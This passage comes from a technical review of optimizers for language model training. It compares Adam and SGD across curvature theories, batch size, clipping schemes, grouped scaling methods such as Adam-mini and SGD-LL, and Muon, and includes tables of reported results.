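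Clipping works here because the gradient is large where the curvature is high. It fails on the quadratic at the start of this section because the curvature there is constant, so L₁ is zero. Crawshaw et al. (2022) extended the theory by giving each parameter its own smoothness condition, with its own constants and gradient entry, and used it to study a generalized form of signSGD. If those constants differ widely, scaling the whole gradient by a single factor is no longer the right correction, because one parameter may be in a region of high curvature while another is in a region of low curvature.

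This theory fits the partial success of global clipping better than the others. But it can't explain on its own why language models in particular need Adam, because Zhang et al. also saw curvature grow with the gradient in ResNets.

### Prediction and correlation

Most of these measurements come from models in the middle or at the end of training, when the optimizer has already influenced the curvature. In Pan and Li's translation experiment, after two epochs of training with SGD, the sharpness along Adam's direction was on average 1/43 of that along SGD's. It was 1/275 after two epochs of training with Adam, and 1/21,000 after twenty. The very low ratios are therefore partly a result of training with Adam, and can't be treated as a property the model had beforehand. The Hessian sums for GPT-2 have the same weakness, because Xie and colleagues measured each one on a model trained with a different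 optimizer.

The proposed causes of Adam's advantage appear together even in a very small model. *Linear Attention Is (Maybe) All You Need (To Understand Transformer Optimization)* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2023) trained a three-layer Transformer with no softmax or feed-forward layers, and only 216 parameters, on linear regression. The model saw 20 lists of five numbers, each with its value under the same random linear function, and had to predict the value for a new list. Adam still beat SGD. The gradient noise was heavy-tailed, SGD's steps had higher directional sharpness than Adam's, and the Hessian was worse conditioned along SGD's path.

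This task has no words or classes, so neither is necessary for a gap between Adam and SGD. But all the suspected causes appeared together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matters. They became more pronounced with heavier-tailed inputs and with more layers. With heavier-tailed inputs, the ratio of the largest to the median curvature was 6.5 to 9.6 times as high for SGD as for Adam, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 times in the standard setting, though it varied a great deal between runs.

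Block heterogeneity comes closest to predicting whether SGD will keep up with Adam, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues can compute it before training starts. It separated the models on which SGD kept up from those on which it didn't, but the sample was small, and convolutional networks differ from Transformers in many other ways. The vision Transformer is the most doubtful case. It had by far the highest heterogeneity, yet Kunstner's team found that SGD matched Adam on balanced ImageNet, and SGD has now beaten Adam on a vision Transformer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues claim only that heterogeneity is one important cause.

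The strongest causal evidence comes from experiments that changed only the curvature or the coordinates. Rearranging the eigenvalues of a quadratic created or removed the gap between Adam and SGD, and rotating the coordinates of GPT-2's parameter space made Adam slower, though how much slower is unclear. After a thorough rotation, each coordinate mixes many parameters, so the gradients should have similar sizes across coordinates and Adam should behave much like SGD with a single adaptive step size (AdaSGD). Xie and colleagues found roughly this, with rotated Adam falling behind even AdaSGD, although they tried only three learning rates.

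The 16% slowdown that Maes and colleagues measured on GPT-2 is much harder to reconcile with the size of the gap between Adam and SGD. In Orvieto and Gower's experiment, a 25% slowdown for Signum corresponded to a loss difference of only 0.06, while SGD with global clipping had a loss 0.55 higher than Adam's. Either the rotation left large differences between groups of parameters, which Adam could still exploit, or most of Adam's lead on GPT-2 doesn't depend on the model's own coordinates.

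## Batch size: when SGD keeps up with Adam

The gap between SGD and Adam depends on the batch size, although word frequencies and the curvature of the loss at a given point do not. Srećković and colleagues found this by looking for settings in which SGD trains a Transformer language model as well as Adam. Most earlier work had studied settings in which SGD fails.

They trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens of SlimPajama, in sequences of 512 tokens. For both optimizers, they tuned the learning rate and momentum and used global clipping. The table gives the best perplexities on text held out from training.

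| Sequences per batch | Tokens per batch | Steps | Adam | SGD | Gap in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 32,768 | about 39,700 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 0.07 |
| 256 | 131,072 | about 9,900 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 524,288 | about 2,500 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 0.81 |

Adam's perplexity varies by only 4%, while SGD's more than doubles. At the two smaller batch sizes, SGD did best with a momentum of 0.98, the highest value they tried, so a higher one might have brought it slightly closer to Adam. The 65.94 figure is the least certain. At high learning rates, some SGD runs succeeded and others diverged, and when this happened they reported the highest stable rate.

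Orvieto and Gower measured a gap of 0.55 between clipped SGD and Adam with the same model size, dataset and number of tokens per batch. Their runs had about two and a half times as many steps, which may explain why their gap was smaller than 0.81.

### Small batches or more steps

Larger batches also mean fewer steps on the same text, so SGD might perform worse because of the shorter training rather than the larger batches. To separate the two effects, Srećković and colleagues trained more models for between 2,500 and 160,000 steps, with batches of 8 to 1,024 sequences. Each sequence was now 2,048 tokens long.

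With the number of tokens fixed, SGD got steadily worse as the batches grew, while Adam improved up to a point. With the number of steps fixed, larger batches meant more data, and Adam gained more from it than SGD did, so the gap still grew with batch size. But at any one batch size, the gap shrank as training went on. With 16 sequences per batch, SGD had overtaken Adam by the end of the longest run.

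So SGD learns with large batches, but slowly. It is unknown whether it would eventually catch up with Adam with batches of 1,024 sequences, because 2,500 steps at that size used the entire budget of 5.2 billion tokens.

The loss on rare tokens fits this. At 1,024 sequences per batch, SGD trailed Adam on both common and rare tokens, but most on the rare ones. At 64 sequences per batch, where SGD had 16 times as many steps, it did not lag more on rare tokens than on common ones.

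SGD finished ahead of Adam in two larger runs that used 16,384 tokens per batch, 1/32 of what Orvieto and Gower used. One trained a 410-million-parameter model for 500,000 steps with 8 sequences per batch. The other trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 850,000 steps with 16 shorter sequences per batch.

### Critical batch size

Larger batches are useful because many processors can work on one batch at the same time. Ideally, doubling the batch would halve the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, so training would take half as long and use the same number of tokens. Beyond some size, doubling the batch reduces the number of steps by less than half. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) defines the critical batch size as the size at which training needs 20% more steps than in the ideal case.

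Suppose a model reaches its best loss in 100,000 steps with 64 sequences per batch. With 1,024 sequences, the ideal would be 6,250 steps. If the model needs 7,500, 1,024 is the critical batch size.

Srećković and colleagues estimate that SGD's critical batch size is close to 1. If SGD needs about the same number of steps at every batch size, doubling the batch doubles the tokens needed to reach the same loss, so even the first doubling far exceeds the 20% allowance. The estimate is an extrapolation, since their smallest batches had 4 to 8 sequences. It also depends on sequence length, which was 512 tokens in some of their experiments and 2,048 in others. It is best read as evidence that SGD gains almost nothing from larger batches at any batch size they tested.

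Adam's critical batch size is much larger than SGD's, but it also changes during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it during the training of two OLMo models, which are open language models trained with AdamW, at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The critical batch size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them during training gave the smaller model a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

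### Clipping at small and large batch sizes

Without global clipping, SGD diverged only when the batches were large. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD did equally well with or without clipping when the batches were small. Gradients also exceeded the clipping threshold more often with large batches.

This is surprising, because noise makes gradients longer. If σ² is the total variance of the gradient from a single sequence, the average squared length of a gradient from B sequences is

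E‖g‖² = ‖∇f‖² + σ²/B

With the same parameters, a smaller batch therefore tends to give a longer gradient and should trigger clipping more often. Clipping was instead more frequent at large batch sizes, so those runs must have reached parameters where the exact gradient was longer. One possible reason is that short runs spend a larger share of their steps early in training. Another is that the steps were too long for the steepest directions, so the parameters kept overshooting the minimum along them. The divergence without clipping is evidence for the second reason.

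In either case, clipping did not mainly protect SGD from unlucky batches, and the gap of 0.81 remained with clipping on. Capping the largest 10% of momentum entries brought SGD closer to Adam but didn't close the gap. Capping 5% or 20% gave similar results.

How much of the gap global clipping closes therefore also depends on batch size. Orvieto and Gower's figure of 39% comes from batches of 524,288 tokens, where SGD needs clipping most. At small batch sizes, little gap remains, and clipping does not narrow it.

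### Adam's memory at small batch sizes

Srećković and colleagues kept Adam's β₂ at 0.95 in nearly all of their experiments, which may have worsened Adam's results at small batch sizes and helped SGD beat it there.

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, express β₂ as a half-life, the number of tokens after which a gradient's weight in v has halved. For β₂ = 0.95 this takes 13.5 steps. With 524,288 tokens per batch, that is about 7 million tokens, but with 16,384 tokens per batch it is only about 220,000. To keep the half-life constant when the batch size changes from B to B′, they set

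β₂′ = β₂^(B′/B)

For the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter runs, this rule would have given a β₂ of about 0.998, if 0.95 is right for 524,288 tokens.

When v has a short memory, Adam can push a rare word's parameter away from its correct value. Suppose each batch is a single token, a word makes up one token in a thousand, and the model already gives it the correct probability of 0.001. The gradient of the word's parameter in the word-frequency model is then 0.001 on 999 batches and −0.999 on the remaining one. These sum to zero, so the parameter should stay where it is. With β₂ = 0.95, the last large gradient has almost no weight in v long before the next one arrives. Adam without momentum then takes hundreds of steps down of nearly one learning rate each and only one larger step up, so the parameter ends about 810 learning rates too low after a thousand batches. With β₂ = 0.9999, the error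 is less than one learning rate.

Marek and colleagues tested the rule on an earlier experiment in which Adam had done worse with 16 or 32 sequences per batch than with 128 or 256. When they adjusted β₂ and retuned nothing else, the small batches did as well as the large ones. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, later tried 216 rules for adjusting the settings of a combined Muon and AdamW optimizer to larger batches. The best rule for language models changed β₂ in the same way, although the best rule for an image task left β₂ unchanged.

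Marek and colleagues also ran the most thorough comparison of optimizers at small batch sizes. They trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens with batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences, so the runs ranged from 1.2 million steps to fewer than 300. At each batch size they tuned the learning rate and momentum parameters of Adam, Muon and Adafactor, and the learning rate of SGD without momentum. All four optimizers did best at the smallest batch size, where their losses were similar, and the differences widened as the batches grew.

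Their larger runs are less favourable to SGD. With 124 million parameters and a tuned learning rate for each optimizer, SGD at batch size 1 ended slightly behind Adam. With 1.3 billion parameters, SGD at batch size 1 matched AdamW at batch size 512. However, that AdamW run used GPT-3's settings without tuning, which Wen and colleagues found to be a weak baseline. Adam at batch size 1 beat both. The fine-tuning experiment on Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, supports using small batches but did not include SGD. It compared Adam, Adafactor and LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices.

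Zhang, Islamov and colleagues found that SGD beat Adam at the smallest batch sizes when they set β₁ equal to β₂, and that tuning the two separately narrowed SGD's lead. Which optimizer wins at very small batch sizes thus depends on how well Adam is tuned, and the difference is small either way.

Small batches help SGD keep up with Adam, but Marek and colleagues lost roughly 30% to 70% of their hardware's efficiency when they used 1 or 2 sequences per batch.

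### Why sign methods gain from larger batches

A stochastic differential equation describes training as continuous motion with two parts, a drift, which is the average movement, and random jitter around it. Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, derived such equations for sign descent and AdamW. Take a parameter whose exact gradient is ∇, and let σ be the standard deviation of its noise in a single sequence. If the noise is normally distributed, the drift at batch size B is

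SGD: −∇
sign descent: −erf(√(B/2) · ∇/σ)

The batch size B changes only the random variation in SGD's steps. In sign descent it also changes the average step, which grows like √B while noise dominates and levels off once the minibatch gradient almost always has the right sign.

Suppose σ is 100 times the exact gradient. Sign descent then moves on average 0.064 of a step in the right direction with 64 sequences per batch, and 0.25 of a step with 1,024. For the same number of tokens, the larger batch gives a sixteenth as many steps, so sign descent needs a learning rate about four times as high to travel equally far. SGD's average step at a given learning rate is the same for both batch sizes, so SGD needs a learning rate 16 times as high.

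In principle SGD could use that rate. Its differential equation predicts the same loss after the same number of tokens if the learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size. But the equation assumes small steps, and the steepest direction limits the learning rate even when there is little noise. SGD seems to have been near this limit already in the small-batch runs. When Srećković and colleagues raised the batch size from 64 to 1,024 sequences, Adam's best learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.005, while SGD's stayed at 0.5, with lower momentum at the larger size.

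The fivefold increase for Adam is close to the predicted factor of four, but this may be luck. The equation for sign descent explains the direction of the effect better than its size. In the 30-million-parameter search, Marek and colleagues found that Adam's best learning rate only tripled between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, while growth proportional to √B would have made it 32 times larger. The equation also leaves out momentum, which averages away part of the noise.

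The effect doesn't require a Transformer. On the nine-parameter test problem, Srećković and colleagues found that larger batches helped Adam and sign descent but not SGD, both when each block contained similar curvatures and when each contained a mixture. The gap was wider in the first case, where the blocks differed from one another. Differences in curvature between blocks therefore amplify the dependence on batch size but aren't its only source.

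Dang and colleagues describe a second way in which noise can cancel the benefit of rescaling. Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature. In a flat direction with a curvature of 0.01, this makes the step 100 times as long, but it also multiplies the noise by 100. They prove that, for any sufficiently large number T of training examples, there is a two-parameter problem on which SGD beats Newton's method with one example per batch but loses to it when a single batch contains all T examples. This holds even if both methods use the best possible learning rate and momentum. With a single batch there is only one step, so making progress in the flat direction matters more than avoiding noise. The theorem doesn't cover Adam, which doesn't divide by the curvature, but it shows that changing only the batch size can reverse the ranking of two well-tuned optimizers.

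### More noise, smaller gap

The 160-million-parameter runs agree with Kunstner and colleagues' full-batch result. The gap between Adam and SGD was smallest where the gradients were noisiest, the opposite of what the noise explanation predicts. The extra steps at small batch sizes help SGD, but they can't fully explain the smaller gap, because the gap also grew with batch size when the number of steps was fixed.

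In the differential equations, sufficiently strong noise hurts SGD more than sign descent. Near a minimum, the loss stops falling at a level set by the jitter, which Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues show is proportional to σ² for SGD but only to σ for sign descent. They also worked out a case of heavy-tailed noise with infinite variance. It reduced the drift of sign descent by only about 11% compared with normal noise of the same scale, whereas SGD would diverge. They take this as support for the older view that Adam copes better with noise.

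Both predictions can be right because they concern different stages of training. Far from a minimum, the speed at which the loss falls matters, and noise reduces that speed for sign descent but not for SGD. Marek and colleagues suspect that language models stay in this stage, because training a larger model on less text usually works better than training a smaller one until it stops improving. The batch-size experiments fit their view.

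### Large batches in reinforcement learning

SGD can also keep up with Adam at large batch sizes when the training is reinforcement learning. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained existing language models on mathematical or programming problems. The model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes successful answers more likely. The batch size was 256, and answers in the mathematical runs could be up to 3,072 tokens long, so a batch could contain 786,000 tokens or more.

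The table shows average scores on six mathematics and science tests. SGD here had no momentum.

| Model | Longest answer in the test | AdamW | SGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 3K tokens | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 8K tokens | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 3K tokens | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 8K tokens | 58.2 | 56.8 |
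| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 3K tokens | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 8K tokens | 27.6 | 29.6 |

Most of these differences are too small to show that SGD is better. Two of the six tests have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by 0.6 points. The smaller Qwen model did clearly better with SGD on programming tests, scoring 8.7 points higher on average with answers of up to 4K tokens. In a longer run of 500 steps, SGD trailed AdamW by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 in most SGD runs and 0.000001 in every AdamW run, so better tuning might have helped AdamW.

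They offer two reasons why Adam's mechanisms matter less here. The model trains on its own answers, which change as it learns, so old gradients soon become a poor guide to new ones. At step 50, the new gradient was nearly perpendicular to the momentum, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the two pointed in almost the same direction. Adding momentum to SGD also lowered the scores of both 8-billion-parameter models.

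The other reason is that the standard deviation of √v across parameters was 22 times smaller than in ordinary fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence, because making every gradient 22 times smaller would reduce the standard deviation just as much without changing the ratios between Adam's effective learning rates. In fact, those rates still ranged from about 0.1 to 100, though most lay between 1 and 10.

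Another possible explanation is that SGD loses little by leaving most of a pretrained model's parameters almost unchanged. In the larger Qwen model, SGD changed only about 0.01% of the parameters by more than 0.00001, compared with about 9% for AdamW, and the scores were almost the same. Pretraining has to move the parameters for rare words a long way despite their small gradients, but a pretrained model has already learned those words.

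## How fine the scaling has to be

SGD gives every parameter the same learning rate, while Adam in effect gives each parameter its own. Intermediate methods share one scale among all the parameters of a layer, a neuron or a token. Adalayer and Adam-mini, for example, are versions of Adam that average the squared gradients over a group of parameters and divide the whole group's momentum by the same number. The table lists how many scales each method would use in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

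| Method | Parameters that share a scale | Number of scales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global clipping | The whole model | 1 |
| Adalayer | Each weight matrix or vector | about 150 |
| Adalayer* | The same, but each output token has its own scale | about 50,000 |
| Adam-mini | Each attention head, neuron or token | about 115,000 |
| Adam | None | 124 million |

### One scale per layer

In *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models*, Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024) built Adalayer to find out which parts of a model need Adam's scaling. They trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters (not counting embeddings) on C4, a collection of web text, in batches of 131,072 tokens.

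Adalayer did better than SGD but worse than Adam, and its results depended much more on the learning rate. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the output layer was the cause, where common tokens receive much larger gradients than rare ones. Adalayer*, which gives the weights of each output token a separate scale, recovered most of Adam's performance. Its effective learning rates differed between tokens by several orders of magnitude. Separate scales for input tokens made no significant difference.

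The effective learning rates of the other weight matrices were remarkably similar, so plain SGD might be enough for them. The exception was the normalization layers, which bring each token's vector to a standard size and then multiply its entries by learned factors. These factors had much lower effective learning rates than the matrices, so an SGD rate that suits the matrices can be far too high for them. Zhao and colleagues then split the model between the two optimizers:

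| Trained with Adalayer* | Trained with SGD | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output layer | Everything else | Better than SGD alone, but unstable at high learning rates |
| Output and normalization layers | Other matrices | About as good and as stable as Adalayer* |
| Other matrices | Output and normalization layers | Better than SGD alone, but worse than Adalayer* and unstable |

The split gives the researcher a second learning rate to tune, which may have helped, so Zhao and colleagues also tested a version with only one. They estimated each layer's scale from 1,000 batches before training and froze the scales of all matrices except the output layer's. On a model with 300 million parameters, this nearly matched Adam's best result. When they also froze the scales of the output and normalization layers, training quickly diverged. So fixed ratios between learning rates are enough for most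 matrices, but the output and normalization layers need scales that change during training.

Adam kept a small lead over most of these hybrids. The batch size also made it easier for them to come close to Adam, because the gap between well-tuned SGD and Adam is much smaller at 131,072 tokens per batch than at 524,288.

### One scale per neuron

*Adam-mini* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by the team that proposed block heterogeneity, reaches a similar conclusion from the curvature. The Hessian is nearly block-diagonal, and its small dense blocks often belong to one neuron each. Within such a block, separate step sizes for single parameters help little, as in the rotated valley. In a one-layer Transformer, Adam's scaling even raised the condition number of all six blocks the paper examined, by factors of 1.7 to 3.7. Gradient descent with one tuned learning rate per block outperformed AdamW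 on this model.

Tuning thousands of learning rates by hand is impractical, so Adam-mini derives them from the gradients:

v_b ← β₂ v_b + (1 − β₂) · mean(g²), with the mean taken over block b

It then divides the momentum of every parameter in the block by √v_b. Each attention head is a block in the query and key matrices, and each token is a block in the embedding and output layers. In the remaining matrices, each block contains the weights that lead into one neuron.

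The mean represents such a block fairly well because, for a single example, the gradients of all weights leading into a neuron are scaled by the same error signal. The gradient of the weight from input j to neuron i is eᵢzⱼ, where eᵢ is the neuron's error signal and zⱼ is the input, so a large eᵢ makes the gradients large throughout the block.

The table shows perplexities for four of the six Llama models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

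| Optimizer | 39 million | 102 million | 271 million | 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 40.80 | 24.67 | 17.18 | 12.45 |
| Adam-mini | 40.41 | 24.19 | 17.04 | 12.37 |

Adam-mini had the lower perplexity at all six sizes, but its loss was only 0.006 to 0.02 lower, so it is safest to conclude that removing 99.9% of the scales did no harm. A coarser grouping, with one scale per weight matrix, made training unstable on GPT-2 and made the loss spike on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

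This also fits the rotation experiments of Maes and colleagues, in which mixing the weights leading into the same neuron didn't slow Adam down. Such a rotation doesn't change the mean of the squared gradients, so it wouldn't affect Adam-mini.

### Effective learning rates

Adalayer* and Adam-mini still rescale every group at every step. Glentis and colleagues asked in 2026 whether SGD could work with a single learning rate if that rate were much higher. They trained a 130-million-parameter LLaMA model on C4 for 5,000 steps of 524,288 tokens. The tuned learning rate was 0.5 for SGD and 0.003 for Adam. But because Adam divides by √v, its effective learning rates, averaged within each layer, were between about 100 and 10,000 for most of training, two to four orders of magnitude above SGD's.

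SGD therefore hardly moved the parameters. By the end of training, they were a distance of 34 from their starting values, compared with 1,300 for Adam.

The gradients in these models are very small relative to the weights. Glentis and colleagues divided the length of each layer's weights by the length of its gradient and found ratios of 1,000 to 100,000 during training, whereas earlier work on image networks had found 1 to 1,000. At a ratio of 23,000, the average they measured at this batch size, one step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights by about 0.002% of their length. Even if all 5,000 steps pointed in the same direction, they would add up to only 11%.

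The explanation for the small gradients starts at the output layer, where a token's gradient combines contributions of one sign from positions where the token comes next and of the opposite sign from all other positions. The model soon learns roughly the right probabilities for frequent tokens, so the two contributions nearly cancel on average, leaving sampling noise that larger batches reduce. Rare tokens have small gradients because they seldom come next and the model gives them low probabilities everywhere else.

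If all the model's probabilities were exactly right, the gradient would contain only noise. With B independent tokens per batch, its typical length would be at most 1/√B times that of the vectors entering the output layer, or 1/724 for 524,288 tokens. Glentis and colleagues prove a bound with the same dependence on B for a model that has learned its frequent tokens well. For the inner layers, their bound on the squared length is looser by a factor of up to 32,000, the size of the vocabulary, but in the layers they checked the factor never exceeded 2.75.

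In their measurements, the ratio of weights to gradients rose about tenfold, from 5,900 with 64 sequences per batch to 58,000 with 65,536. Pure noise would have raised it 32-fold, so part of the gradient doesn't average away. The trend still helps explain why SGD falls further behind Adam as batches grow.

### What limits SGD's learning rate

Small gradients alone wouldn't hold SGD back. If every gradient were 1,000 times smaller, a learning rate 1,000 times higher would produce the same steps. But SGD diverged at learning rates above 0.5, and Glentis and colleagues trace this to two irregularities in the gradient.

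A single layer's gradient sometimes spikes, especially early in training. At a high learning rate, one spike can change the layer's weights far too much.

The other is that frequent tokens have oversized gradients in the output layer, as we would expect from the derivation based on word frequencies. Early in training, the squared length of a token's gradient is roughly proportional to its frequency, so a token with a frequency of 0.1 would have a gradient about 32 times as long as one with a frequency of 0.0001. The imbalance grows with batch size because averaging removes noise but keeps the consistent part of each gradient. For these two tokens, the consistent parts differ by a factor closer to 1,000. Adam's steps, by contrast, were similar in length for all tokens.

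To allow a higher learning rate, Glentis and colleagues cap both irregularities. In the output layer, they first shorten the momentum of any token i that is longer than δ:

m̃ᵢ = min(1, δ/‖mᵢ‖) · mᵢ

Then they limit the step of every layer, including the output layer:

step = min(1, τ/RMS(ηm)) · ηm

where RMS is the root mean square of the entries, and m̃ replaces m in the output layer. The token threshold δ was 0.001 for all models. The layer threshold τ was 0.0005 for the models with 130 and 350 million parameters, 0.0002 for 1 billion and 0.0001 for 7 billion. They call the method SGD-LL, for "large learning rate".

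The earlier example with one common word and a thousand rare ones shows how a cap per token can succeed where global clipping fails. The words' parameters have the gradients 0.1w and 0.0001w, and all start at w = 1. With η = 1,000, the common word's parameter diverges, because each step multiplies it by −99. If we cap each word's gradient at 0.0001, that parameter moves by at most 0.1 per step, so it reaches the minimum after ten steps and at worst bounces around within 0.1 of it. The cap shortens only the common word's gradient, one of 1,001, and the rare words' parameters get halfway to the minimum in 7 steps instead of 693.

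### Results with both clips

The table gives the validation losses. The models with 130 and 350 million parameters used 524,288 tokens per batch, and the two larger ones used twice as many.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Adam | SGD | SGD-LL | Learning rate of SGD-LL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 million | 2.6 billion | 3.11 | 5.07 | 3.24 | 100 |
| 350 million | 7.8 billion | 2.78 | 4.14 | 2.85 | 200 |
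| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.51 | 3.95 | 2.60 | 300 |
| 7 billion | 100 billion | 2.21 | 3.48 | 2.26 | 300 |

SGD-LL ended 0.05 to 0.13 behind Adam. The largest model averaged 57.6% accuracy on eight language tasks when trained with Adam, 55.2% with SGD-LL and 31.9% with SGD. With a GPT-2-style model of 125 million parameters and different web text, SGD-LL trailed Adam by 0.26, so the size of the gap depends somewhat on the architecture and data.

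Neither clip was enough by itself on the 130-million-parameter model:

| Clipping | Learning rate | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers only | 0.5 | 5.06 |
| Layers only | 1 | 7.29 (diverged) |
| Tokens only | 0.5 | 5.00 |
| Tokens only | 1 | 4.52 |
| Tokens only | 5 | 6.35 (diverged) |
| Both | 100 | 3.24 |

At the old learning rate of 0.5, each clip changed the loss by less than 0.1, so the improvement must come mostly from the higher rate that the two clips allow together. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism.

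### Is SGD-LL still SGD?

For 98% of training, the clips shortened the momentum of fewer than 100 of the 32,000 output tokens, and at most steps they didn't limit any layer. After an unstable early phase, the step with clipping pointed in almost the same direction as the step without it. So most of the time, most parameters got ordinary momentum SGD updates with the same learning rate. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that most weight matrices have similar effective learning rates.

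But if those hundred tokens are the most common ones and frequencies follow Zipf's law, they make up about 47% of the text. Without separate limits for them and for the layers, training fails at these learning rates. SGD-LL is best described as SGD with coarse adaptivity that switches on when a layer or token exceeds its limit. It shows that a model can be trained without a separate scale for every parameter, but not that all parameters can be treated alike.

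### The weak baseline

The claim that SGD-LL closes most of the gap depends on an unusually poor SGD baseline. The 130-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 159 with SGD. Orvieto and Gower reached 38 using tuned, globally clipped SGD on a slightly larger model with the same number of tokens per batch. Adam's perplexity was close to 22 in both studies. Srećković and colleagues reached 66 at this batch size with half as many training tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the SGD baseline had a higher loss than the 130-million-parameter model trained with Adam.

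Chance doesn't explain this, since three of four random seeds gave losses between 5.05 and 5.07, and the other was worse. The settings probably do. Glentis and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for SGD. They left its momentum at 0.9 and used no clipping. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ and no noise, SGD with momentum is stable for learning rates up to

η = 2(1 + β) / ((1 − β)λ)

This is 38/λ for β = 0.9 and 198/λ for β = 0.98, so higher momentum alone might have allowed a learning rate about five times as high. That is much smaller than the 200-fold increase that the two clips allowed.

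If we take a perplexity of 38 as the baseline instead, SGD-LL closes about three quarters of the gap in loss on the smallest model, rather than 93%. This figure is rough because the datasets and models differ. The remaining gap to Adam is more useful because it doesn't depend on the baseline. It is 0.13, much smaller than the 0.55 that Orvieto and Gower measured for global clipping.

Longer training narrowed the gap with Adam for both versions of SGD. With 52 billion tokens, 20 times the original amount, the 130-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.85 with Adam, 2.89 with SGD-LL and 3.40 with plain SGD. Even then, plain SGD had a higher loss than SGD-LL had reached with 2.6 billion tokens.

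### Normalizing columns, rows and signs

Some of the same researchers had already compared finer and coarser scaling more directly. In *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA models on C4 without momentum and normalized each gradient matrix in one of four ways. The table gives the perplexity for each, with a stabilized version of Adam for comparison.

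| Normalization | Entries that share a scale | 130 million | 350 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | None | 40.42 | 27.95 |
| Rows | Weights from one input | 37.67 | 21.63 |
| Columns | Weights into one neuron or output token | 28.85 | 20.38 |
| Singular values | One singular direction | 25.25 | 18.73 |
| Stabilized Adam | None | 22.20 | 16.80 |

The finest scaling, sign descent without momentum, did worst, as it often does when gradients are noisy. Normalizing a column keeps the relative sizes of its entries, so entries close to zero still get small steps. Adam also scales each parameter separately, but it bases each scale on an average over many batches.

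Normalizing by row did worse than normalizing by column, mainly because of the output layer. Each row there contains the weights from one input feature to all tokens, so normalizing it leaves the frequent tokens' entries much larger than the others.

Adding momentum only to the output layer, where the gradients vary most between batches, lowered column normalization's perplexities to 22.57 and 16.32. The resulting optimizer, SCALE, needs barely more memory than SGD. It still uses Adam for the few vector parameters, such as those of the normalization layers, which Zhao and colleagues had found to need adaptive scales.

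At 1 billion parameters, SCALE reached a perplexity of 13.49, compared with 15.79 for ordinary Adam. But that Adam result was weak: in their 2026 study, Glentis and colleagues reached 12.32 with Adam at the same size, on the same dataset and number of tokens, though with larger batches. Compared with their result, SCALE trails Adam by 0.09 in loss, as SGD-LL does.

### Muon and the singular directions of a matrix

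Normalizing singular values is the idea behind Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. A weight matrix turns one vector into another, and any such matrix M can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

Muon replaces the momentum matrix M = UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly M connects each pair. Removing Σ sets all the singular values to 1, so a layer changes equally along all these directions, including those with little gradient.

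This can differ sharply from what coordinate-wise scaling does. Take the momentum matrix

5.05  4.95
4.95  5.05

Its singular values are 10, for the direction in which both inputs rise together, and 0.1, for the direction in which one rises and the other falls. All four entries are positive and of similar size, so taking the sign gives a matrix of ones. The weak direction has vanished completely. Muon gives

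1  0
0  1

in which both directions have strength 1.

Computing the singular values exactly would be slow. As *NorMuon* (2025) describes, Muon instead divides the matrix by its length and then applies the following update, usually five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each round turns every singular value s into a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵ and leaves U and V unchanged. The constants a, b and c are chosen so that the values end up close to 1.

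Muon now trains language models at least as well as Adam. It reached lower losses than AdamW on all three language models in *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026), and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes using it in the final training run of an 80-billion-parameter model. That report cites earlier work in which Muon matched AdamW with about half the computation. When Wen and colleagues tuned optimizers more carefully, the best new ones had a much smaller advantage.

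Muon's success is strong evidence against the claim that scaling must be per coordinate. If we rotate the inputs or outputs of a layer, Muon's step rotates with them, so Muon doesn't use the individual coordinates inside a matrix. Unlike global clipping, it changes the direction of the gradient. The equalization doesn't have to cover the whole matrix each time. *MuonBP* (Khaled, Ozkara and colleagues, 2025) applied it separately to pieces of each matrix, with a full version at regular intervals, and lost no performance on an 8-billion-parameter model.

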